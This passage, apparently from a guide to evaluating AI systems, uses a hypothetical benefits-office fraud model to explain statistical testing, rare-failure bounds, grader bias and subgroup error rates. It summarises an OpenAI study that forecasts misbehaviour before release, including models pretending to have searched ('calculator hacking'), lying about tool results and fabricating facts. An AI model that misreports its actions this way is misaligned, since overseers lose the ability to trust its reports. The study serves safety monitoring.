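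Any field that staff fill in after they become suspicious, such as the date of a home visit, could give the fraud model a shortcut. This shortcut is easy to find by checking when each field is filled in.

Anyone who trained a model on the same images would probably get the same fault with the ink. D'Amour and colleagues describe a less predictable problem, which they call underspecification. The training data may support several rules that score equally well on the test, and nothing in the usual procedure determines which one the model will learn.

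Suppose a single gang filed most of the frauds in the training data, always with an invented employer and a prepaid phone number. One model might learn to flag unregistered employers and another to flag prepaid phones. The two clues nearly always occur together in the test set, so both models are 97 percent accurate. Then a charity gives prepaid phones to 5,000 honest claimants. The model that flags prepaid phones flags almost all of these claimants, and its accuracy over the year's 200,000 claims falls to about 94.5 percent, while the other model's accuracy doesn't change.

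D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets where training starts. The copies scored about equally on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which probe how a model behaves under particular changes. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

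The office can run a simple stress test itself by taking 1,000 claims, changing only the type of phone number, running them again and counting how many outputs change. It doesn't need to know which claims are fraudulent, since the type of phone number doesn't make an honest claim fraudulent. However, someone must first suspect that the model relies on phone type. The office could also ask the supplier to train the model five times with different seeds and list the claims on which the five versions give different outputs. This second test doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature beforehand.

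### When the claims in use differ from the claims in the test

The charity's phones are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and the cases the system handles in use. A change in the mix of claimants can be enough to raise the error rate. If a bad year for the local economy doubles the share of claimants with irregular income from 5 to 10 percent, the error rate of the model that made all its errors on that group rises from 3 to 6 percent, while that of the model that was equally accurate for every group stays at 3 percent.

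A natural response is to test the model on the cases it will meet in use. OpenAI tried this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave after release. Conventional safety tests use prompts written or selected because they are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

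The researchers start with real conversations between users and an older model. They pick a user message at random, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders to count the known kinds. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

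The study covered about 1.3 million anonymised conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. Its forecasts of how often each category would occur were mostly within a factor of two to five of the true rates. When the true rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time.

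The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The large errors came mainly from the simulated environment, where the software that generated replies and the tools available to the model did not quite match the real product. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also tested for distribution shift, since people may ask a new model different things. They had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked, and most of the large errors remained.

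They had also registered a prediction in advance that the simulation would beat a very lazy method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. It didn't. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all of them was no better (p = 0.66). Four of the categories show how mixed the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

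| | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed. It beat the lazy method in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release. It also beat forecasts from OpenAI's conventional tests in 6 of the 9 categories where the researchers could compare them. The researchers do not treat this second result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

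The GPT-5.4 forecasts were made partly after the model's release. The researchers improved the simulation six weeks after registering their first predictions, though they say nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes yet. All of them work for OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private conversations. With a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

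The benefits office could do the equivalent by running last year's claims through the model before using it to decide new ones. The claims should go through the office's own software as the office receives them, with bad scans and missing pages. Testing on a tidy file prepared for the supplier would repeat OpenAI's mistake with the environment. Michigan's system could not read scanned documents, and a trial on real faxes would have exposed that before anyone received a fraud finding because of it.

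## How many test cases a claim about rare errors needs

Even if the supplier's answer key is right and the 10,000 claims are a random sample of the kind the office receives, luck affects the test result. With the same model and the same true error rate, another 10,000 claims might have produced 280 errors or 325. A confidence interval gives the range of true error rates compatible with the number of errors the testers counted.

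For a sample this large, the 95 percent interval is roughly:

measured rate ± 1.96 × √[measured rate × (1 − measured rate) ÷ *n*]

Here *n* is the number of test cases. For 300 errors in 10,000 claims, the part after the ± comes to 0.33 percentage points. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of this kind, gives an interval of about 2.7 to 3.4 percent. The office should therefore expect between 5,300 and 6,700 wrong decisions a year. (The "95 percent" describes the method. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.)

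That is precise enough to plan a budget. The office knows much less about missed frauds, because only 200 of the test claims were fraudulent. The model missed 60 of them, or 30 percent, with an interval of about 24 to 37 percent. Over a year, the model could miss about 950 to 1,500 frauds.

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent of each other. If the 10,000 claims came from 5,000 people who each filed two nearly identical ones, the model would usually get both of a person's claims right or both wrong. The test would then contain only about 5,000 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would widen to about 2.5 to 3.5 percent. The claims can differ in difficulty, since a random sample includes easy and hard ones in roughly the right proportions.

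The right interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the supplier is reporting. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. The fraud model always gives the same output for the same claim, so its accuracy on the 10,000 test claims is exactly 97 percent and needs no interval. The range of 2.7 to 3.4 percent is for its error rate on future claims. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so even its benchmark accuracy is uncertain.

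NIST compared methods for calculating confidence intervals, using results from 22 language models. The usual formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark) but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark questions themselves). Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An office choosing between two suppliers needs to compare generalized accuracy, because the claims it will handle are not the ones in the test.

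### What a test without failures can support

Some errors are so serious that the office will ask for a separate guarantee about them. Suppose a flag stops a claimant's payments, and the model's worst possible error is wrongly flagging someone who is terminally ill. The supplier says this never happened in 10,000 test claims.

Let *p* be the true rate of this failure among all claims. The chance that *n* random claims contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, statisticians set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

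(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. A test of 10,000 claims with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean 60 wrongly flagged terminally ill people a year. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the supplier needs about 30,000 claims without a failure. For 99 percent confidence instead of 95, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the supplier needs about 46,000.

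A good model can fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the rate the supplier states, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 claims. After one failure, the supplier needs about 47,000 claims in total to support the same statement.

The supplier may prefer to repair the model and keep adding to the same count of passed tests. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) warns against this because a bad repair can introduce new faults of any size. He recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair. This seems even more important for a learned model, where a repair rarely affects only one kind of claim.

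### Failures that appear only in use

A model can pass a clean test and then fail repeatedly in use, simply because it handles many more cases there. If the failure rate is *e*, the test has *m* cases and the model then handles *N* cases in use, the chance of seeing no failure in the test and at least one afterwards is:

(1 − *e*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*]

The office will handle 1,000,000 claims in five years. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 claims has a 90 percent chance of being clean, and at least one failure in the five years is almost certain. The chance of both is therefore about 90 percent. The result depends on the true rate:

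| True failure rate | Chance of a clean test | Chance of a clean test, then at least one failure in use | Expected failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1 |

The test is good at catching a type of failure that would happen a thousand times in use, but it will probably miss one that would happen ten times. To reduce the chance of missing the rarer type from 90 percent to 5 percent, the supplier would have to test 300,000 claims.

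The office doesn't know which row of the table describes its system. Littlewood cites a result he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993: a system that has run without failure for some length of time has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. After *m* cases without a failure, the chance of *N* more is then about *m* ÷ (*m* + *N*). After 10,000 claims without a failure, the office would have an even chance of getting through the next 10,000, which arrive in less than three weeks. Its chance of going five years without a failure would be 1 percent.

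The gap is larger for chatbots. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably reveal no failures, but ten billion prompts in use would produce about a hundred.

They also examine getting around the problem by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt and extrapolating from the nearest misses. They tried this on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models, the forecast was lower than the worst case in a larger set of prompts. Such a forecast can miss a rare kind of prompt that is absent from the test. The benefits office has the same problem if its test set includes no terminally ill claimants, because near misses on other people's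 claims may reveal little about theirs.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI, and the one-in-a-billion standard for safety-critical systems shows how quickly testing time grows as failures get rarer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate of the rate.

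Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then reject two shortcuts. One is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. According to Littlewood, progress is this slow because frequent faults show up early and leave the rare ones behind. In IBM's records for nine products, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years.

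The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood explains that this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

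The effect can be large at the benefits office too. Suppose it buys two models, each wrong on 3 percent of claims, and sends any claim on which they disagree to a caseworker. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.09 percent of claims, or 180 a year. Now suppose that each model makes all its errors on the 5 percent of claims from people with irregular income, and is wrong on 60 percent of those. Even if the errors are independent within that group, both models will be wrong on 36 percent of its claims, or 3,600 a year. That is 20 times as many, and no caseworker will see them because the models agree.

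### Other evidence and more modest targets

Other evidence can supplement testing. When British experts assessed the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, they also considered how its makers had developed the software and what an analysis of the code had found. According to Littlewood, they concluded that the evidence didn't support the original target of one failure in 10,000 demands but did support one in 1,000, which proved sufficient for the plant. He accepts that such judgments are often good, but objects that nobody knows quite how much each kind of evidence adds to the others.

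Bayesian methods combine an assessor's earlier beliefs with test results. The assessor states how probable different failure rates were before the test, and the results raise or lower those probabilities. Few people could defend a complete set of probabilities, so in a conservative version the assessor makes only one modest statement and makes the most pessimistic assumptions about the rest.

Suppose that before testing, the assessor is 90 percent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 test claims without a failure, the chance of a failure on the next claim is at most about 1 in 72,000, even under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. If the assessor starts only 50 percent sure, the bound is 1 in 26,000. An assessor who had considered every rate equally likely would put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Much of the improvement therefore comes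 from the initial belief, and the supplier of an opaque model must explain the basis for it. The record of an earlier version could provide one, but OpenAI's study of simulated deployment showed that failure rates can change a lot from one model to the next.

Littlewood offers a more practical way to use extra evidence. Sizewell B's protection software has 100,000 lines of code, but a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Nobody would believe the software is perfect, but the backup may be simple enough to prove correct. The calculation pessimistically assumes that a backup with any flaw fails whenever the software does. If the software fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the probability that both fail is 1 in a million, provided that the software's failures are independent of whether the backup is flawed.

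The office could similarly adopt a rule that a caseworker must review any claim from a terminally ill person before it loses payments. A programmer can read and check that rule. The 1 percent is still a judgment, and the result averages two very different situations. The rule most likely works and prevents every such failure, but there is a small chance that it does nothing.

Modest targets are also easier to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that running 4.61 million tests is practical for many small programs. If none of the tests fails, that is enough to show with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. His team at a British defence laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine running at a sixteenth of its capacity would finish 4.61 million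 tests in a little over two hours. Some programs have so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. Ashmore doesn't claim that the results are very precise, but says an estimate within a factor of ten is enough to show which part of a larger system most needs improvement.

Butler and Finelli concede that a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to run would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. The fraud model is closer to that system than to a flight computer, since it can score a year's claims in minutes. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. Ashmore could check answers automatically against a formal specification, but no such specification exists for fraud. If an investigator needs half a day to check one claim, 30,000 claims would take one person almost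 70 years.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Because checking outputs is expensive, evaluators may want to use another AI model as a grader to decide whether each output is right, as is already common for language models. RAND reports that such graders suffer from bias, low robustness and disagreement with experts, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields. When errors are rare, even a good grader can give a very misleading error count.

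Suppose a model's true error rate is 0.1 percent, and the grader flags 90 percent of errors but also 1 percent of correct outputs. In 100,000 outputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 errors and 999 of the 99,900 correct outputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs, about 8 percent, would be real errors. Reporting the flagged share as the error rate would give 1.09 percent, almost 11 times the true figure.

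If the tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, there is a simple correction. Let *p* be the true error rate, *q* the share of outputs the grader flags, *s* the share of real errors it catches and *f* the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags. The flags come from both real errors and correct outputs:

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

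In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders.

The tester has to estimate *s* and *f* by comparing the grader with human judgments. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 outputs are correct and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10 of them. The estimate of *f* is 1 percent, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. With the lower value, the corrected error rate is almost 0.7 percent, or almost seven times the true rate. With the upper value, it is negative, which is impossible. The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in *f* can be larger than the error rate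 the tester is trying to measure.

The same uncertainty matters much less when errors are common. For a model with a 3 percent error rate, the same grader would flag 3.67 percent of outputs, and the corrected rate would lie between about 2.1 and 3.6 percent.

People would have to check about 190,000 correct outputs to measure the grader's false-flag rate, *f*, precisely enough to estimate the 0.1 percent error rate to within 0.05 percentage points. If they graded the model's outputs themselves, about 15,000 would give the same precision. For errors this rare, using a grader with a 1 percent false-flag rate increases the number of outputs people must check, at least when the tester relies on this formula alone.

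Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the test sample. They also suggest checking a few outputs of each kind first, then concentrating the remaining human effort where it will narrow the interval most, which is mostly on correct outputs when errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) takes a similar approach, using simulation. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew new values for both accuracy rates 10,000 times, recalculated the correction each time, and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

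Official guidance now covers part of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. This is sensible, but with a 0.1 percent error rate, a representative sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about one real error, far too few to estimate *s*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft guide for organisations that develop or deploy AI, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

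A tester may also go wrong by reusing values of *s* and *f* from another model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the test cases change, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. But a grader may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions answered by two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

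The cause was a poor grader, whose *s* − *f* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each model and weakening the conclusion when it is small or varies between models. Another method, which starts from the human-checked answers and gives the grader less weight when it is unreliable, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

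The office can avoid much of the problem with *f* by having people check every output the grader flags. In the earlier example, they would check 1,089 outputs instead of 100,000 and remove the 999 false flags from the count. They would still have to look for the 10 errors the grader missed among the other 98,911 outputs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would most likely contain none. Targeted sampling can reduce the number of outputs they need to check to find those errors.

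## Comparing error rates between known groups

Some errors are easier to find because they affect people the office can already identify. Of the 10,000 test claimants, 500 have irregular income. Suppose the office sorts the model's 300 errors by type of income and finds that 150 of them involve those 500 people. The model is still 97 percent accurate overall, but it is wrong for 30 percent of claimants with irregular income and about 1.6 percent of everyone else (150 of 9,500).

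Researchers call a breakdown like this a disaggregated evaluation. The office can do one without seeing inside the model if it has the result for each test claim and a field showing the claimant's group. Irregular earners file about 10,000 of the office's 200,000 claims a year, and the model would get 3,000 of those wrong. The caseworkers in the earlier example get about 5 percent of claims wrong. If they do no worse on irregular income, giving them these 10,000 claims would reduce wrong decisions from 3,000 to about 500.

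### Each kind of error, group by group

A group's error rate depends partly on how common fraud is in it. The model misses 30 percent of frauds but wrongly flags only 2.4 percent of honest claimants, so a group with more fraud would have a higher error rate even if both of those percentages were the same for everyone. The office should therefore count false positives and false negatives separately. The result might look like this, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

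| | Irregular income | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 150 of 500 = 30% (26–34%) | 150 of 9,500 = 1.6% (1.3–1.9%) |
| Honest claimants flagged | 146 of 490 = 30% (26–34%) | 94 of 9,310 = 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) |
| Frauds missed | 4 of 10 = 40% (12–74%) | 56 of 190 = 29% (23–36%) |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 6 of 152 = 4% | 134 of 228 = 59% |

The model wrongly flags honest irregular earners about 30 times as often as other honest people. Its overall precision is 37 percent, but about 1 in 25 flags on irregular earners is correct, compared with more than half of flags on everyone else.

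The office learns very little about missed frauds, because only ten of the irregular earners were fraudulent. The 40 percent miss rate is higher than the 29 percent, but the interval is so wide that the model could easily be better at catching fraud in this group.

### Choosing the groups before looking at the errors

If the model's 40 input fields were all yes-or-no questions, the office could form 3,120 groups from pairs of answers. If it compared each group with all other claims at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 156 groups would show a significant difference by chance, even if the errors had nothing to do with any of the fields. Anyone who reads through the 300 errors and then picks out a group such as "women who moved house in March" has done the same search informally.

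The office should therefore write down its groups before it opens the list. Good candidates are groups the law protects, people whose claims look unusual, and people whom a mistake would especially harm. If someone notices a group with a suspicious error rate only afterwards, the office can test the suspicion on new claims.

Even a short list of comparisons needs a correction. If there are no real differences, 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance threshold have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a difference counts only if its p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large arising by luck) is below 0.0025.

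The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than (rank ÷ 20) × 0.05, and reports that difference and all those ranked before it. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the tester reports three differences, compared with only one under Bonferroni. On average, up to 5 percent of the reported differences may be false alarms. That seems acceptable when the purpose is to find people for whom the model works badly.

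No correction would change the finding about irregular earners. At the average error rate, the model would have made about 15 errors on them, but it made 150.

### Groups with very few cases

Suppose 40 of the test claimants needed an interpreter, and the model got all 40 right. Solving (1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05, as for the rare errors above, gives a rate of about 7 percent, so the model's true error rate for these people could be more than twice the 3 percent average. If it were exactly 3 percent, a test of 40 people would still show no errors 30 percent of the time.

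A supplier might accurately describe this result as "no significant difference between groups", but a group this small would almost never produce a significant difference unless the model were terrible. The report should give the number of people tested and the upper limit. Better still, the supplier can test more claims from the same group. After 400 claims without an error, the limit would be about 0.7 percent.

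Groups shrink quickly when testers combine attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 possible groups by sex, age and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than 10 patients. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so nobody checks how the system treats them.

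An alternative is to pool, which means letting each small group borrow information from the rest. A simple version adds *m* imaginary average claims to every group:

estimated rate = (errors in the group + *m* × overall rate) ÷ (claims in the group + *m*)

For example, the overall error rate might be 3 percent, with *m* = 40 and a group of 10 claims. If the group's true error rate is 6 percent, its raw rate will typically be off by about 7.5 percentage points, since a single error moves it by 10. The pooled estimate will typically be off by 2.8 points. But if the true rate is 30 percent, the raw rate will typically be off by about 14 points and the pooled estimate by 22, nearly always because it is too low. Pooling therefore improves estimates for groups with error rates close to the average but hides groups with much higher rates.

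Herlihy and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling groups that have something in common. Their regression starts from the overall rate and adds an adjustment for each attribute, such as irregular income, and another for each combination of attributes. A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. The estimate for older women with irregular income would then move towards the 30 percent rate for all irregular earners instead of the overall 3 percent. In tests on the diabetes data and on speech recognition results, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. It should still do badly for a small group whose combination of attributes causes errors that the individual attributes do not.

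### Gender Shades and later tests of face recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known test of commercial software, found a combination of this kind. The paper begins with a face recognition system that scored 97.35 percent on a standard set of celebrity photos in 2014. Nobody had broken that figure down by race or gender. By one estimate, 77.5 percent of the people in the photos were men and 83.5 percent were White.

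Buolamwini and Gebru tested a simpler task, classifying a face as male or female. They collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and typical skin colour differs between the two groups of countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

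Overall, the three products were right about 93.7, 87.9 and 90.0 percent of the faces. Microsoft's, the best of them, had these error rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Darker skin | 6.0% | 20.8% |

IBM's and Face++'s products misclassified 34.7 and 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. These women made up 21.3 percent of the faces but between 61 and 72 percent of each product's errors. According to MIT News, for women with the darkest skin type, two of the products had error rates above 46 percent, which is close to guessing.

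Breaking the results down by one attribute at a time would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 percent for all women and 12.9 percent for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 percent for darker-skinned women. If the two disadvantages in the table simply added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been 1.7 + 6.0 = 7.7 percent.

The African photos tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photos were good and people's skin colour varied widely. Microsoft's product made errors on 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and on no one else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 10 percent. But the confidence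 interval for the roughly 154 darker-skinned women starts at about 17 percent, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap.

The cause of the difference in error rates is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru say that skin colour may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes later experiments in which skin type alone had very little effect. A buyer can act on a difference between groups without knowing its cause, but an engineer needs to know the cause to repair the model.

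These products are no longer current, and guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. In 2019, a NIST study of recognition found that most algorithms' ability to match two photos of the same person varied between demographic groups, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). The algorithms differed a lot, however. In searches of a large photo database, those that gave the most equal results across groups were also among the most accurate (NIST, 2019), so buyers don't always have to give up accuracy to get more equal results.

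NIST still publishes such comparisons. Its *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, covers 50 groups formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each algorithm's threshold is set so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall, and the table lists the groups with the best and worst error rates and the ratio between those rates. NIST also gives a practical reason to consider the two kinds of error separately. Failures to match two photos of one person depend heavily on picture quality, so better lighting or a camera that adjusts for height can help. False matches occur even with perfect photos, for instance when the training data contained too few people from a group, so better lighting won't fix them.

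False matches still cause harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot shoplifters. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. A benefits office that doesn't record ethnicity could likewise compare error rates across its branches.

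### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

Group comparisons can also reveal a kind of error that barely affects the usual accuracy figure. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens to people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers used 13,140 short recordings of interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia and some without. In April and May 2023 they ran each recording through Whisper twice. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. Checking these by hand confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses any invented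 text that came out the same both times.

Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up facts about people or a fake website address. That is about one in 220 of all transcripts. When one speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a line about a blood-soaked stroller.

Whisper invented text in 92 of 5,335 recordings of people with aphasia (1.7 percent) and in 95 of 7,805 recordings of people without it (1.2 percent). The separate intervals, about 1.4 to 2.1 percent and 1.0 to 1.5 percent, overlap slightly. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, though people often assume otherwise, so the right check is an interval for the difference itself. That interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, which excludes zero (p = 0.019). The calculation treats the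 recordings as independent, but many came from the same speaker, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The gap persisted when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background.

Pauses seem to explain part of the gap in error rates. On average, recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable speech for 41 percent of their length, compared with 15 percent for the other speakers. In the researchers' regression, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28 percent. Once the regression accounts for pauses and the number of words, the effect of aphasia is not clearly different from zero. Anyone who pauses a lot may therefore have the same problem, and a comparison by diagnosis alone would miss them.

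When the researchers reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text in 12 of them. Nine were from people with aphasia, but 12 cases are too few to show that the update helped one group less. Services from five competing companies invented nothing on the same recordings. However, this comparison is biased against Whisper because the researchers chose those recordings because Whisper had failed on them, and a competitor might fail on others.

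The industry's usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If Whisper doubles the length of 1.4 percent of its transcripts with invented text, the error rate rises by only about 1.4 percentage points. Harmless slips, such as a missing "the", could cause the same increase.

People with aphasia also fare worse on word error rate, the usual measure. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services, correcting for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Every service had a word error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The best service's rate was about 12 percent for these speakers and 6 percent for others. However, the transcripts date from October 2023, and at least one service has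 since replaced its model.

Newer evidence suggests that both problems persist. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper is still widely used and that developers have trained other models on its output. Its large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3 percent of recordings that contained no speech, a 2025 result reported in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that a modified version produced over 80 percent less invented text on such recordings with no loss of accuracy on speech, so a buyer should ask which version a product contains. As for ordinary mistakes, the best of four systems in a 2025 benchmark had a median word error rate of about 21 percent on aphasic speech, according to *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026).

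Speech recognition systems also make more errors for people with dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that Whisper's word error rate on spoken commands was about 14 percentage points higher for this group. The estimated difference for people with mild impairment was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. However, *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) found that all three systems it tested made more errors on German recordings of people with mild impairment.

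### When the comparison itself misleads

A comparison between groups depends on the answer key as much as the overall accuracy does. Suppose caseworkers used to investigate nearly every irregular earner but few regular earners. The key would record most of the frauds among irregular earners and miss many among regular earners. If the model passed 95 uninvestigated frauds by regular earners, its true error rate for that group would be 2.6 percent rather than the measured 1.6 percent, and the gap between the groups would look larger than it is.

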